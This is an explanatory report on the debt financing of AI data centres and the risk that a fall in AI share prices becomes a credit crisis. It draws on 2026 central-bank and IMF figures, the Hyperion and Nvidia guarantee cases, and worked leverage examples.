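| Indicator | On an orderly path | On a disorderly path | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage arrears of borrowers with excellent credit | No higher in technology and finance cities than elsewhere | Rise in those cities first and then spread | Savings can hide trouble for two or three quarters |
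| Spending by the top fifth of earners | Grows about as fast as everyone else's | Falls while other households' spending holds up | It also falls when share prices do |
| Prices of loans to software companies | Traded prices are steady and private funds' valuations stay close to them | Traded prices fall sharply and funds' valuations lag far behind | A general rise in interest rates lowers prices too |
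| Payroll-tax receipts | Keep pace with GDP | Fall behind GDP while taxes on profits grow | Changes in tax law, and inflation |

Counts of arrears among people with high credit scores should use the score at the time of the loan. A borrower's score falls after a missed payment, so a count based on today's scores will miss most of the borrowers in trouble. Borrowing against homes, early withdrawals from retirement accounts and growing card balances should give earlier warning than arrears, since people usually turn to these before they stop paying the mortgage.

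Chen cites estimates of the top fifth's share of American consumer spending that range from 47 to 65 percent, depending on the survey, so changes within one data source are more reliable than comparisons between sources. If the top fifth's spending fell just after a drop in share prices, lost wealth would be a more likely cause than lost pay.

Software loan prices would probably move first, because traders act on expectations. Chen says private funds report values 60 to 90 days late and base them on models, so the gap between those values and the prices of similar traded loans is more informative than either figure alone. Chen would count it as evidence against the scenario if that gap stayed within 2 percentage points through 2028 and software loan defaults stayed below their historical rate.

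Payroll-tax receipts are probably the best of the four for following the whole loop. Every working day, the US Treasury publishes the amount employers have withheld from pay. This covers everyone on a payroll, including people who have moved to a worse-paid job. A fall in these receipts by itself could mean an ordinary recession. If they fell relative to GDP for several quarters while profits and profit taxes grew, a shift of income from workers to owners would be a much more likely explanation.

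## Who has borrowed to build AI, and how much

The debt that pays for AI could also cause disorder, even if hardly anyone loses a job. Data centres cost billions of dollars before they earn anything, so the companies that build them borrow against what they expect customers to pay years from now. Companies issued more than $680 billion of AI-related debt in the first ten months of 2026, compared with about $130 billion in all of 2023. These figures come from the Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*. The Fed also counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that seven large companies have made but not recorded as debt.

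### Who owes what to whom

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually rent most of their computing power from cloud companies under contracts lasting several years. The cloud company may in turn lease the data centre from a developer, often before construction starts. The developer then sets up a special-purpose company, whose only business is owning that data centre, to borrow against the rent. If this company fails, its lenders can seize the data centre, but they usually have no claim on the developer's other property.

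| Party | What it promises or pays | When it loses money |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Payments for computing over several years | Its sales do not cover the computing bill |
| Cloud company | Rent for the data centre, whether or not it needs the space | The lab stops paying and no one else will pay as much |
| Developer and co-owners | A small part of the building cost, as shareholders | The tenant leaves, or construction runs late or over budget |
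| Bondholders, banks, insurers and private credit funds | Most of the building cost, as loans | The rent stops and the data centre sells for less than the debt |
| Guarantor, often a chip maker or the cloud company | A payment if the tenant defaults or the assets lose too much value | Either of these happens |

A loss reaches the lenders only if several other companies can't absorb it first. If a lab fails and its cloud company is Microsoft or Alphabet, the lab's shareholders lose their money and the cloud company's profits fall, but the cloud company still pays its rent. Lenders are in a much weaker position if the tenant is a young cloud company that depends on one lab for most of its income.

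Lenders also don't share losses equally. The special-purpose company can divide its debt into slices, and holders of the safest slice get their money first. The Fed found that the riskier slices belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, other private debt funds and business development companies, which are investment funds that lend to smaller firms.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana, which costs about $27 billion, shows how this works with a very strong tenant. Meta formed a joint venture to build the data centre, with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owning 80 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). If Meta had sold bonds and built it alone, the debt would have appeared in its accounts. The venture's bonds were rated A+ and yielded 6.58 percent. At that rate, the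 interest on $27 billion is nearly $1.8 billion a year.

Meta's rent has to cover those payments. When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said the leases would run for four years at first, with options to extend, but the bonds run until 2049. Bondholders needed protection in case Meta left early, so Meta also gave a residual-value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation and is worth up to $28 billion.

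For example, if Meta left when the agreed value was $20 billion and the campus was worth $12 billion, it would pay the $8 billion difference. Without the guarantee, the venture's owners would bear that loss first, and the bondholders would bear any loss beyond the owners' stake. With the guarantee, the bondholders lose money mainly if Meta cannot pay, or if it leaves after the guarantee expires and the campus is worth less than the remaining debt.

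US accounting rules keep most of this off Meta's balance sheet. A company books a lease only when it starts to use the building, and it books a guarantee of this kind only if it will probably have to pay. According to *How to Read an AI Headline*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), Meta considers payment unlikely, so it has recorded no liability. But Meta could owe both the rent and the guarantee, and it reports the sum of the two as its maximum exposure.

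Meta therefore keeps much more of Hyperion's risk than its balance sheet shows. An investor estimating how much Meta owes should count most of the project as Meta's debt.

### What the late-2026 totals measure

Central banks published several very large figures in November 2026. The figures are easy to confuse because some are totals at a given date, some are amounts over a period, and some are maximums that may never fall due.

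| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $3 trillion | Fed | Off-balance-sheet commitments of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle |
| More than $4 trillion | ECB | Off-balance-sheet commitments of the same seven companies and Anthropic |
| About $800 billion | Fed | Debt that the seven companies have booked |
| More than $680 billion | Fed | AI-related debt that all companies issued in 2026, up to October |
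| More than $1.1 trillion | Fed | AI-related public debt outstanding |
| Close to $1 trillion | Fed | Exposure of the largest US banks to technology and data-centre finance |

The Fed's $3 trillion consists of more than $1 trillion in leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion in purchase contracts and guarantees. Many of the purchase contracts are "take-or-pay", which means the buyer owes the money even if it no longer wants the goods. Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the total from the companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Purchase contracts account for $1.93 trillion of this, including $707 billion at Alphabet and $279 billion at Nvidia. Leases that have not started account for $1.14 trillion, including $329 billion at Microsoft, the largest amount. Guarantees for other companies account for $115 billion, or about 4 percent.

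The Fed warns against comparing this total directly with debt. The total is an undiscounted sum of payments due over many years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $100 billion due in 15 years is worth only about $48 billion today. The companies will also receive something in return for most of the money, such as electricity, chips or the use of a building.

Anthropic's future spending commitments probably account for most of the gap between the Fed's figure and the ECB's. The company has disclosed about $895 billion of them, which would raise Cape Fear Advisors' total to nearly $4.1 trillion. That only roughly matches the ECB's figure, because the ECB's is for mid-2026 and the two central banks use different methods.

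Adding a lab's promises to those of its suppliers also counts some computers twice. Anthropic promises to pay Alphabet for computing, and Alphabet promises to pay others for the equipment and power to provide it. If Anthropic pays, Alphabet can use the money to meet its own commitments. The Bank of England's estimate for hyperscalers is also just over $4 trillion, but it includes booked debt (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026), so its similarity to the ECB's figure is partly a coincidence.

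Definitions also explain why estimates of new debt differ. The Fed counts public bonds and bonds that companies sell to large institutions without full registration, but it leaves out some privately placed debt, so its $680 billion probably understates total AI borrowing. On 10 November, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, put the expected full-year total at more than $800 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Hyperscalers' own bonds, a narrower category, came to $121 billion in 2025, according to Roytburg's *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (2026).

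All these measures show borrowing growing very quickly, and much faster than the bank Morgan Stanley predicted in a prominent forecast. In July 2025 it estimated that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres through 2028. It expected $1.4 trillion to come from hyperscalers' own cash, $800 billion from private credit, $350 billion from private equity and similar investors, and the remaining $350 billion from corporate bonds and securities backed by data centres. By the Fed's broader definition, companies issued nearly twice that last amount in the first ten months of 2026.

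The banks' $1 trillion is the hardest figure to interpret because some of the borrowers could repay their loans even if AI failed completely. It covers large technology firms, developers, special-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). A 3 percent loss would cost the banks $30 billion. The Fed still describes the banking system as sound.

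Outsiders know even less about how much banks have lent or promised to private credit funds. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites an estimate of about $220 billion from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators. Commercial estimates run from $270 billion to $500 billion.

### Circular financing and guarantees

Some of the demand for AI chips depends on money from the companies that sell them. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the chip maker's products. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, although the only money it has received is its own.

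Cloud companies and chip makers hold more than $100 billion of such investments in AI developers and cloud start-ups, Barr said in a November speech (summarised in EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). He noted that this is a small part of the suppliers' balance sheets but essential funding for the companies that receive it. The investments can raise suppliers' reported profits in another way. According to the ECB, Alphabet and Amazon record gains as "other income" when the value of their stakes in Anthropic rises.

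A supplier may invest in a customer because it expects the customer to grow, so circular financing is not always a sign of weak demand. Selling shares to a supplier is also safer than borrowing from it, because the customer has nothing to repay. In the telecoms boom of the 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products and lost heavily when those customers failed. Circular financing still depends on the labs' own customers eventually paying enough to replace the suppliers' money. If they don't, a supplier loses both its sales to the labs and the value of its shares in them.

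Guarantees tie suppliers more closely to their customers because suppliers can have to make new payments in a crisis. Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that a borrower has pledged as collateral. If a chip maker guarantees that a set of chips will be worth $300 million and the lender can sell them for only $100 million after a default, the chip maker owes $200 million.

The reason the chips have lost value matters a lot to the chip maker as guarantor. If it has brought out a much better chip, it has to pay on the guarantees for the old ones but is probably selling plenty of new ones. If demand for computing has collapsed, it has to pay just as its sales fall.

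In August 2026 Nvidia signed a guarantee for a data-centre campus in Ohio that the energy company SB Energy is developing and OpenAI is to rent. Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if the tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying. That maximum is 30 times the total of the guarantees Cape Fear Advisors found in Nvidia's mid-year accounts. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and shrinks over 20 years.

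### Long loans and short-lived chips

A data-centre building can last for decades, but AI hardware stays useful for only four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Chips usually lose value before they wear out, because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity and customers will pay less for time on the old ones. Old chips can still earn money on less demanding work while computing is scarce.

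Suppose a company buys chips for $1 billion and borrows $800 million of it for five years at 9 percent. It repays the loan in equal yearly instalments of about $206 million. The chips earn $280 million a year after running costs, so the company has about $74 million left after the loan payment.

| What the chips earn | Total over five years | Loan payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $280 million every year | $1,400 million | $1,029 million | The company repays easily |
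| $280 million for three years, then $120 million | $1,080 million | $1,029 million | The company repays only if it has saved most of its early profit |
| $280 million for three years, then nothing | $840 million | $1,029 million | The company defaults even if it has saved everything |

In the worst case, the company still owes $362 million after three years. Before selling the chips, the lender is $139 million short if the company has saved its entire surplus of $223 million, and $362 million short if it has paid the surplus to shareholders. Loan terms that restrict such payouts can therefore matter almost as much as the life of the chips.

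A cautious lender could instead demand repayment within three years. To keep the yearly payment at $206 million, it could lend only about $521 million, and shareholders would have to contribute $479 million instead of $200 million. A shorter chip life therefore makes existing loans harder to repay and reduces how much companies can safely borrow in the future, by about a third in this example.

IMF staff applied the same idea to ten hyperscalers in the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in April. They calculated that these companies spread the cost of their buildings and equipment over about seven years on average, although advanced chips could be obsolete within two. The yearly charge is

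*yearly depreciation = value of buildings and equipment / useful life*

The companies' buildings and equipment are worth 46 percent of their yearly revenue, so the yearly depreciation charge is about 6.6 percent of revenue if they last seven years and 15.3 percent if they last three. Shortening their assumed life from seven years to three would therefore reduce profit before interest and tax by about 9 percent of revenue, close to the IMF's result. If the buildings and equipment were worth as much as a year's revenue, a three-year life would eliminate the profit.

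Depreciation is only an accounting charge, but companies whose equipment ages faster also have to buy replacements sooner. The IMF staff estimate that if these companies borrowed all the extra money to pay for this, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The yearly cost of insuring that debt against default would increase by about 0.6 percentage points, from a range of 0.2 to 1.6 percent.

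IMF staff regard obsolescence as mainly a business risk for hyperscalers, without major direct consequences for financial stability. That seems right for these companies, especially since the scenario shortens the life of everything they own, including buildings. A start-up that rents out chips and has no advertising or software business to fall back on is much more like the company in the worked example.

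### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Much of this finance depends on the labs earning enough to pay for the computing they have ordered. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) summarises the company's securities filing of 2 November 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, but quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

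The $895 billion of future commitments is about 13 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $90 billion a year, which the company could not afford if its revenue stopped growing now. But one more quarter of 47 percent growth would raise yearly revenue to about $100 billion. That would cover the average payment but leave little for wages and other expenses.

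The filing is good evidence that demand for AI is real, since investors' money alone cannot produce $17 billion of quarterly revenue from customers. It also shows how much of the revenue from its future growth Anthropic has already committed to suppliers. The payment dates matter more than the total. A company can survive a bad year if most payments are due later or can be postponed, but it could run out of cash while growing quickly if large payments are due early.

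### How closely this resembles 2008

The best argument that companies can bear this debt is that the largest ones earn so much. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that, until 2026, strong cash flow let hyperscalers invest heavily without borrowing much. Barr said their total investment and borrowing had not yet passed those of telecoms companies in the boom that began in 1995, although 樊 reports that the pace of investment could soon exceed that of the telecoms boom. Barr worried less about direct losses because debt still finances only a limited part of the AI boom and the largest banks have plenty of capital.

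Investors have also been willing to lend. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote in a letter to members of the European Parliament on 6 November that euro-area investors had absorbed hyperscalers' new bonds smoothly. The companies paid more to borrow, but the effects on similar companies were small and temporary. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, sees more strain in the United States and thinks competition from hyperscalers is one reason borrowing costs are higher there. Both could be right, since American markets have supplied much more of the money.

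By contrast, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a box in the ECB's November review, compares the AI boom with the years before the 2008 crisis. Lichtenberg sets out five parallels from it.

| Parallel with 2008 | What it means for AI | Where the comparison is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-like promises outside the accounts | Unstarted leases, purchase contracts and guarantees | Very profitable companies made most of these promises |
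| Revenue that comes back to whoever paid for it | Suppliers fund the customers who buy their products | Suppliers often buy shares, which customers do not have to repay |
| Credit ratings that investors may not believe | Hyperscalers pay more to borrow even though their ratings are high | Investors who demand higher yields are at least not ignoring the risk |
| Loans that last longer than what they paid for | Chips may be obsolete before borrowers have repaid | Houses usually outlast mortgages, so here the AI risk is greater than in 2008 |
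| Leverage outside the banks | Private credit funds and insurers hold much of the riskier debt | Many of these funds lock up investors' money for years |

Companies have taken such debts back before, which makes the first parallel stronger than it looks. In December 2007 Citigroup said it would bring $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles onto its balance sheet to prevent forced sales and credit rating downgrades. The ECB describes a slower scenario for AI, in which disappointing earnings gradually bring the full debt onto hyperscalers' balance sheets and weaken their credit ratings.

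The vehicles in 2007 held long-term assets but borrowed for short periods, so they ran out of money when lenders refused to renew. Hyperion doesn't have this problem because its bondholders can't ask for their money back before the bonds fall due. The risk is higher at data centres still under construction, where developers often start with a short-term bank loan and plan to replace it with longer-term debt. If bond investors have lost interest by the time they try to do so, a sound project could run out of money before it opens.

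The financially strongest companies are also the ones central banks can measure best. Microsoft or Alphabet could pay rent on a half-empty data centre for years. The debt is more worrying at smaller cloud companies and developers with one or two big customers. Their lenders would have trouble if those customers failed and no large company had guaranteed the rent.

### Indicators of growing fragility

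The indicators below track how much of the boom relies on borrowing and how easily one disappointment could hurt several companies.

| Indicator | On an orderly path | On a disorderly path | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-funded share of AI investment | Falls as revenue from AI grows | Keeps rising while revenue growth slows | AI's share of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies rose from under 6 percent in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026 |
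| Guarantees for other companies | Shrink as data centres open and tenants pay | Grow faster than construction and cover weaker tenants | $115 billion in mid-2026, or $220 billion with Nvidia's August guarantee (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Loan length against chip life | Borrowers repay while the chips still earn well | Loans get longer, or borrowers refinance old chips to avoid repaying | Hardware lasts four to six years (Shaping Tomorrow); no public average for loans |
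| Reliance on a few labs | Many paying customers share the computing capacity | Two or three labs account for most new contracts | Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion |

Companies can easily make the debt-funded share of their investment look low by leasing data centres. A company that invests $100 billion and has $70 billion of its own cash has to borrow the other $30 billion, or 30 percent. If it leases a $30 billion data centre instead of building it, its accounts at first show $70 billion of investment and no borrowing. An observer should therefore count new leases as both investment and debt.

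Loan length also has to be judged against what the loan finances, because long loans are normal for buildings but not for chips. Hyperion's bonds, which mature in 2049, would be alarming if they financed only chips. It is most useful to compare the debt that will remain on a set of chips in three years with the price of similar three-year-old chips today. Resale prices also change faster than the useful lives that managers choose for their companies' accounts.

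Guarantees may give the earliest warning of the four, since lenders often ask for one when they don't trust the tenant to pay. A rise in guarantees is more worrying if several cover the same lab, because its failure would require several payments at once. Public companies describe their guarantees in quarterly footnotes but don't always name the tenant, and private developers may publish no accounts at all.

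## How a fall in AI share prices could become a credit crisis

A fall in AI share prices could become a credit crisis through investors who borrowed to buy shares and companies that will soon need new loans. These investors and companies may have to sell at any price, while people who own their shares outright become poorer but can wait. Lenders who lose money on the forced sellers may then refuse credit to firms and households that have nothing to do with AI.

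In October 2026 the IMF put a drop in AI-related asset prices first among its three main risks to the financial system. According to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), the IMF did not expect the drop alone to threaten stability, but thought it could if existing weaknesses amplified it. The size of the fall may therefore matter less than how much borrowed money is behind the shares.

### Why the same loss costs an indebted owner more

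Suppose a fund owns $100 million of AI shares and owes $80 million, so it has $20 million of capital and a leverage of 5. If the shares fall 10 percent, its capital halves to $10 million. To bring its leverage back to 5, it has to sell $40 million of its remaining $90 million of shares, leaving $50 million.

For a fund that wants to return to its former leverage, *L*, the rule is

*forced sale = (L − 1) × loss*

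Each dollar of loss therefore leads to one dollar of sales at a leverage of 2, four dollars at 5 and nine dollars at 10. Suppose each dollar of forced sales takes another 10 cents off the value of what indebted funds hold, which forces more sales. The losses then add up to

*total loss = first loss / (1 − 0.1 × (L − 1))*

The table applies this to $100 million of shares that at first lose $2 million.

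| Leverage | Owners' capital | Total loss | Share of capital lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no debt) | $100 million | $2 million | 2% |
| 2 | $50 million | $2.2 million | 4% |
| 5 | $20 million | $3.3 million | 17% |
| 10 | $10 million | $20 million | All of it, and lenders lose $10 million |

The last row is too pessimistic, because funds own fewer shares as they sell, and low prices attract buyers. The 10 cents is also an assumption. The true figure depends mostly on how many investors have cash and are willing to buy, which can change within days.

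### From a margin call to a refusal to lend

A bank that lends against shares usually sets a limit, such as 80 percent of their value. After the 10 percent fall, the fund's $90 million of shares support a loan of only $72 million, so the bank makes a margin call, a demand for $8 million. If the fund doesn't have the cash to pay, it has to sell $40 million of shares, because each sale also reduces the collateral behind the rest of the loan.

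The bank can also become more cautious and lower its limit. If it will lend only 70 percent, the fund has to sell about $57 million. This is one way seemingly manageable leverage can turn dangerous "overnight", as the finance professor Valentina Bruno put it in a discussion reported in *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* (Peck, 2026).

Withdrawals can force sales even at a fund with no debt. Suppose a fund has $10 million in cash and $90 million in private loans, and investors ask for $20 million back. After paying out its cash, it still needs $10 million. If buyers offer only 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell $12.5 million of loans. The remaining investors then have claims of $80 million on loans worth $77.5 million at the fund's own valuation, or $62 million at the sale price. Each investor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others. Many private credit funds prevent such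 forced sales by limiting withdrawals, often to about 5 percent of the fund each quarter, but investors who need cash may then sell other assets.

Companies get into trouble when a loan falls due and no lender will refinance it on similar terms. Suppose a developer owes $800 million on a data centre that was worth $1 billion when the bank made the loan. Share prices of AI companies fall, and valuers now put the data centre at $850 million. A new lender that will finance 70 percent of that value offers $595 million. The developer has to find the other $205 million, even if its tenant has never missed a payment.

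If the developer can't find the money, its lender may seize the data centre and sell it. The sale sets a lower price for similar buildings, so other lenders' loans that looked safe now exceed their limits as well. Banks cut lending for the same reason that funds sell shares. A bank with a leverage of 10 that loses $2 billion has to shrink by $18 billion or raise new capital to restore that ratio, and some of the customers it turns away will be sound businesses. The Federal Reserve's May *Financial Stability Report* (2026) makes the general point that heavily indebted financial firms may be unable to absorb losses without disrupting their normal business.

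### A forced sale that did not spread

The hedge fund Situational Awareness went through the first part of this sequence in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had grown it to well over $20 billion in about two years. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that the fund had borrowed from banks to buy more shares. It held shares in suppliers to the AI industry such as the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and the cloud company Nebius. All four stocks plunged within a month as investors worried about heavy spending and higher borrowing costs, and the fund's lenders made margin calls.

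Citadel, a larger hedge fund firm, bought the debt-financed part of Situational Awareness's share portfolio. The deal took less than a day, and the discount helped Citadel gain nearly 6 percent in July, as Stenlund (2026) reported in *Hedgefondjätten köpte rivalens aktier till reapris*. Citadel later closed the positions at a profit, according to *Hedge fund of the year* (2026). Shares in the portfolio rose on news of the sale, so part of the earlier fall may have come from traders who expected Situational Awareness to dump its holdings.

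Losses like this are a normal part of investing, and the finance professor Christian Lundblad said in the same IMF discussion that people who make excessive bets should sometimes bear the cost. The losses stayed with the fund's investors, as they should in an orderly transition. But that outcome depended on a buyer that had plenty of money and hadn't made the same bet. If several large funds had held the same shares with the same leverage, they would all have been trying to sell.

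### What happened after 2000 and after 2007

The technology crash that began in 2000 and the housing bust that led to the 2008 crisis both wiped out trillions of dollars of paper wealth, but the housing bust did far more damage. The table uses rounded figures from official US statistics and stock-market records.

| | Technology crash | Housing bust and financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in prices | The Nasdaq index fell 78% from March 2000 to October 2002 | House prices fell by between a quarter and a third from their 2006 peak; the S&P 500 fell 57% |
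| Size of losses | At least $5 trillion of share value | About $7 trillion of housing wealth, plus losses on shares |
| Who held them | Households, pension funds and mutual funds, mostly without debt | Homeowners with mortgages, and banks that held mortgage securities |
| Borrowing | Loans to buy shares peaked at about $280 billion, under 2% of the value of US shares | More than $10 trillion of home loans; some investment banks had a leverage of about 30 |
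| Output | Fell by less than 1% | Fell by about 4% |
| Jobs | 2.7 million lost by August 2003; unemployment peaked at 6.3% | 8.7 million lost; unemployment peaked at 10% |

A homeowner who had put down 10 percent lost the whole down payment if the house's price fell by 10 percent. An investment bank with a leverage of 30 lost all its capital if its assets fell by just over 3 percent. Many of these banks also borrowed overnight or for a few weeks, so lenders who doubted them could withdraw their money almost at once. The technology crash also hurt companies with debt, notably in telecommunications, but most people who lost money on internet shares had not borrowed to buy them.

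Central banks might also find it harder to cut interest rates now than after the crash of 2000. The Fed cut its main rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, which supported house-building and car sales while technology companies cut back. In its November 2026 review, however, the ECB noted that the major central banks had been tightening policy because of inflation, and that markets expected more rate rises. A similar crash could therefore do more harm this time, even if investors had borrowed no more than they had then.

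Two cases are weak evidence, but a much longer record supports the same conclusion. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied share and house prices in 17 countries over about 140 years. They defined a bubble as a rise in real prices of more than one standard deviation above trend, followed by a fall of more than 15 percent within three years. They then tracked output per person for five years after each economic peak, comparing bubbles that came with fast credit growth to those that did not.

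When a share bubble burst after slow credit growth, the recession was not much worse than an ordinary one. If credit had grown fast, the recession was deeper and the recovery slower. Housing bubbles with fast credit growth did the most harm, leaving output per person several percent lower even after five years.

The definition includes only booms that ended in a fall, so the study shows how much damage a bust does, not how likely one is. Credit booms may also happen when people are reckless in other ways, in which case the study would attribute to debt some of the damage caused by other mistakes. The biggest limitation for AI is that the study measures only bank loans, while much of the money for data centres comes from bonds and private credit.

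### What could amplify a fall in 2026

Hedge funds are the most obvious amplifier of a fall in share prices. Peck reports IMF figures that put their assets at nearly $13 trillion, double the 2020 level, and calculates that $7.7 trillion of this is borrowed. That leaves about $5 trillion of investors' own money, so average leverage is about 2.6. According to 樊, the Fed found that hedge-fund leverage was the highest since its data began in 2013 and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it, which makes the average less reassuring than it would be if every fund were close to it.

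The IMF also found that large funds' shareholdings have overlapped more since 2022, and that the prices of widely held shares swing more in a sell-off. If a bank lends to ten hedge funds that all own the same chip makers, a fall in those shares could weaken all ten borrowers at once, even though the bank may think it has spread its risk. In his speech of 16 November, Barr warned that indebted hedge funds might have to sell quickly after a sharp reversal, and urged banks to keep watching trading partners with large AI positions (summarised by EconoTimes).

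Hedge funds could also spread losses from AI shares to government bonds. Their share of the US Treasury market rose from about 4 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2025, largely through highly leveraged trades. A fund that needs cash for a margin call on AI shares may sell Treasury bonds because they are easier to sell. If enough funds do so, yields rise and companies pay more to borrow. Higher yields also reduce what investors will pay for profits many years away, which lowers AI share prices further. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) of the IMF warn about leveraged bond trades and the effect of higher yields on AI valuations.

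Investors used to count on government bonds rising when shares fell, but the IMF said in April that repeated supply shocks had weakened that relationship. A fund that borrowed against both shares and government bonds could face margin calls on both in the same week.

People who never chose to bet on AI can be exposed through index funds, which hold companies in proportion to their market value. Suppose AI-related companies make up 40 percent of an index and lose half their value, while other share prices stay the same. The index falls by 20 percent. AI companies now make up a quarter of the index, so for every $100 that frightened savers withdraw, the fund sells $75 of shares in companies unrelated to AI.

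Some funds have to sell whenever prices fall. A leveraged exchange-traded fund that promises investors twice the daily return on a share or index might have $100 million of capital and $200 million of exposure. After a 10 percent fall it has $80 million of capital and $180 million of exposure, and it must cut its exposure by $20 million to restore the two-to-one ratio. Traders who have sold options that protect other investors against falling prices also often sell shares in a falling market. In April the IMF listed both groups as possible amplifiers of a fall in prices.

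Private credit funds are already under some strain. The Fed reported that prices of business development companies, which lend to smaller firms, had recently fallen. Funds were still limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more money than they put in. In April the IMF thought any trouble would probably stay contained, because only some funds allow early withdrawals. But it saw signs of more defaults ahead, which could make investors doubt company debt in general.

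AI companies and their shareholders are both borrowing, which multiplies the risk. Suppose a company's assets are worth twice its capital, and a fund leveraged five times owns its shares. If the assets lose 5 percent of their value, the shares should lose about 10 percent and the fund half its capital. Vamvakidis and Wu report that hyperscalers are taking on more debt and that investors are using leverage to buy AI shares. According to Treasury Today, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson had said a year earlier that more debt in the AI sector could mean bigger losses if sentiment changed.

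Circular financing makes it easier for a fall in share prices to damage debt. Vamvakidis and Wu describe a review of 14 such deals since 2023, in which companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. Even if the companies spent all of this money on keeping those promises, they would still need $450 billion from customers or new investors, and they would also have to repay the debt. If one of them got into trouble, its suppliers' shares would probably fall too, and the debt in the deals would look less safe.

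Barr, quoted by Lichtenberg, said these links could also make a sell-off worse because it is "hard to know where risk resides". An investor who cannot tell which lender has the bad loans may pull money out of all of them.

### What would limit the damage

Banks are in much better condition than in 2007. The Fed reported in November that their capital was close to record levels and that few relied heavily on deposits that customers could withdraw quickly. Their main weakness is the large unrealised losses they still have on fixed-rate assets, which are unrelated to AI but would grow if long-term interest rates rose. The ECB was also confident that euro-area banks could absorb shocks, because they had ample cash, spare capital and strong profits.

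Household debt is below its historical median relative to GDP, and most homeowners owe much less than their homes are worth, though late payments on car loans are well above normal. A fall in AI shares would reduce spending by people who own shares, but most of them could keep paying their mortgages as long as they kept their jobs. A repeat of 2008 is therefore rather unlikely unless rapid job losses came at the same time.

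Business debt is high compared with past decades but has been slowly falling relative to GDP. A country enters Greenwood and colleagues' business "red zone" for predicting crises only if business debt has risen sharply over three years, so the United States is outside it. By this measure, and by that of Jordà and colleagues, the AI boom looks more like the share bubbles that did limited damage. But neither measure would count leases that companies have signed but that have not yet started.

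The Fed noted that large technology companies might use guarantees and circular financing to absorb losses that would otherwise hit the wider financial system, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026) in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. This would probably help lenders in a moderate downturn, when Microsoft or Alphabet can easily pay, but much less if demand for AI collapses.

People in the financial industry have become more worried about AI. In September and October the New York Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, funds and other firms about the main risks over the next 12 to 18 months, and 87 percent named AI, compared with 50 percent of 20 contacts in the spring. A broad fall in risky assets came second at 52 percent, followed by higher long-term interest rates at 48 percent. Only about ten more people named AI than in the spring, so the survey is weak evidence of how likely a crisis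 is. The contacts mentioned AI more often than cyberattacks or government debt, but thought those two could have the worst consequences.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

A partial test came soon afterwards, on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a week later.

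Chip makers' shares did much worse than the wider market. The PHLX index of these shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A fund that held only this index, at a leverage of 4, and sold nothing as it fell would have lost all its capital.

Whether credit stayed orderly is clearest for the period up to 28 October, when the data in the Fed's report end.

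| Market | Condition up to late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company bonds | Borrowers paid less above government yields than the long-run median; the premium was little changed for strong companies and slightly higher for weak ones |
| New bond sales | Companies had sold more than $680 billion of AI-related debt since January |
| Short-term funding | Money market funds were still growing, and pressure on bank deposits was far below its 2022 peak |
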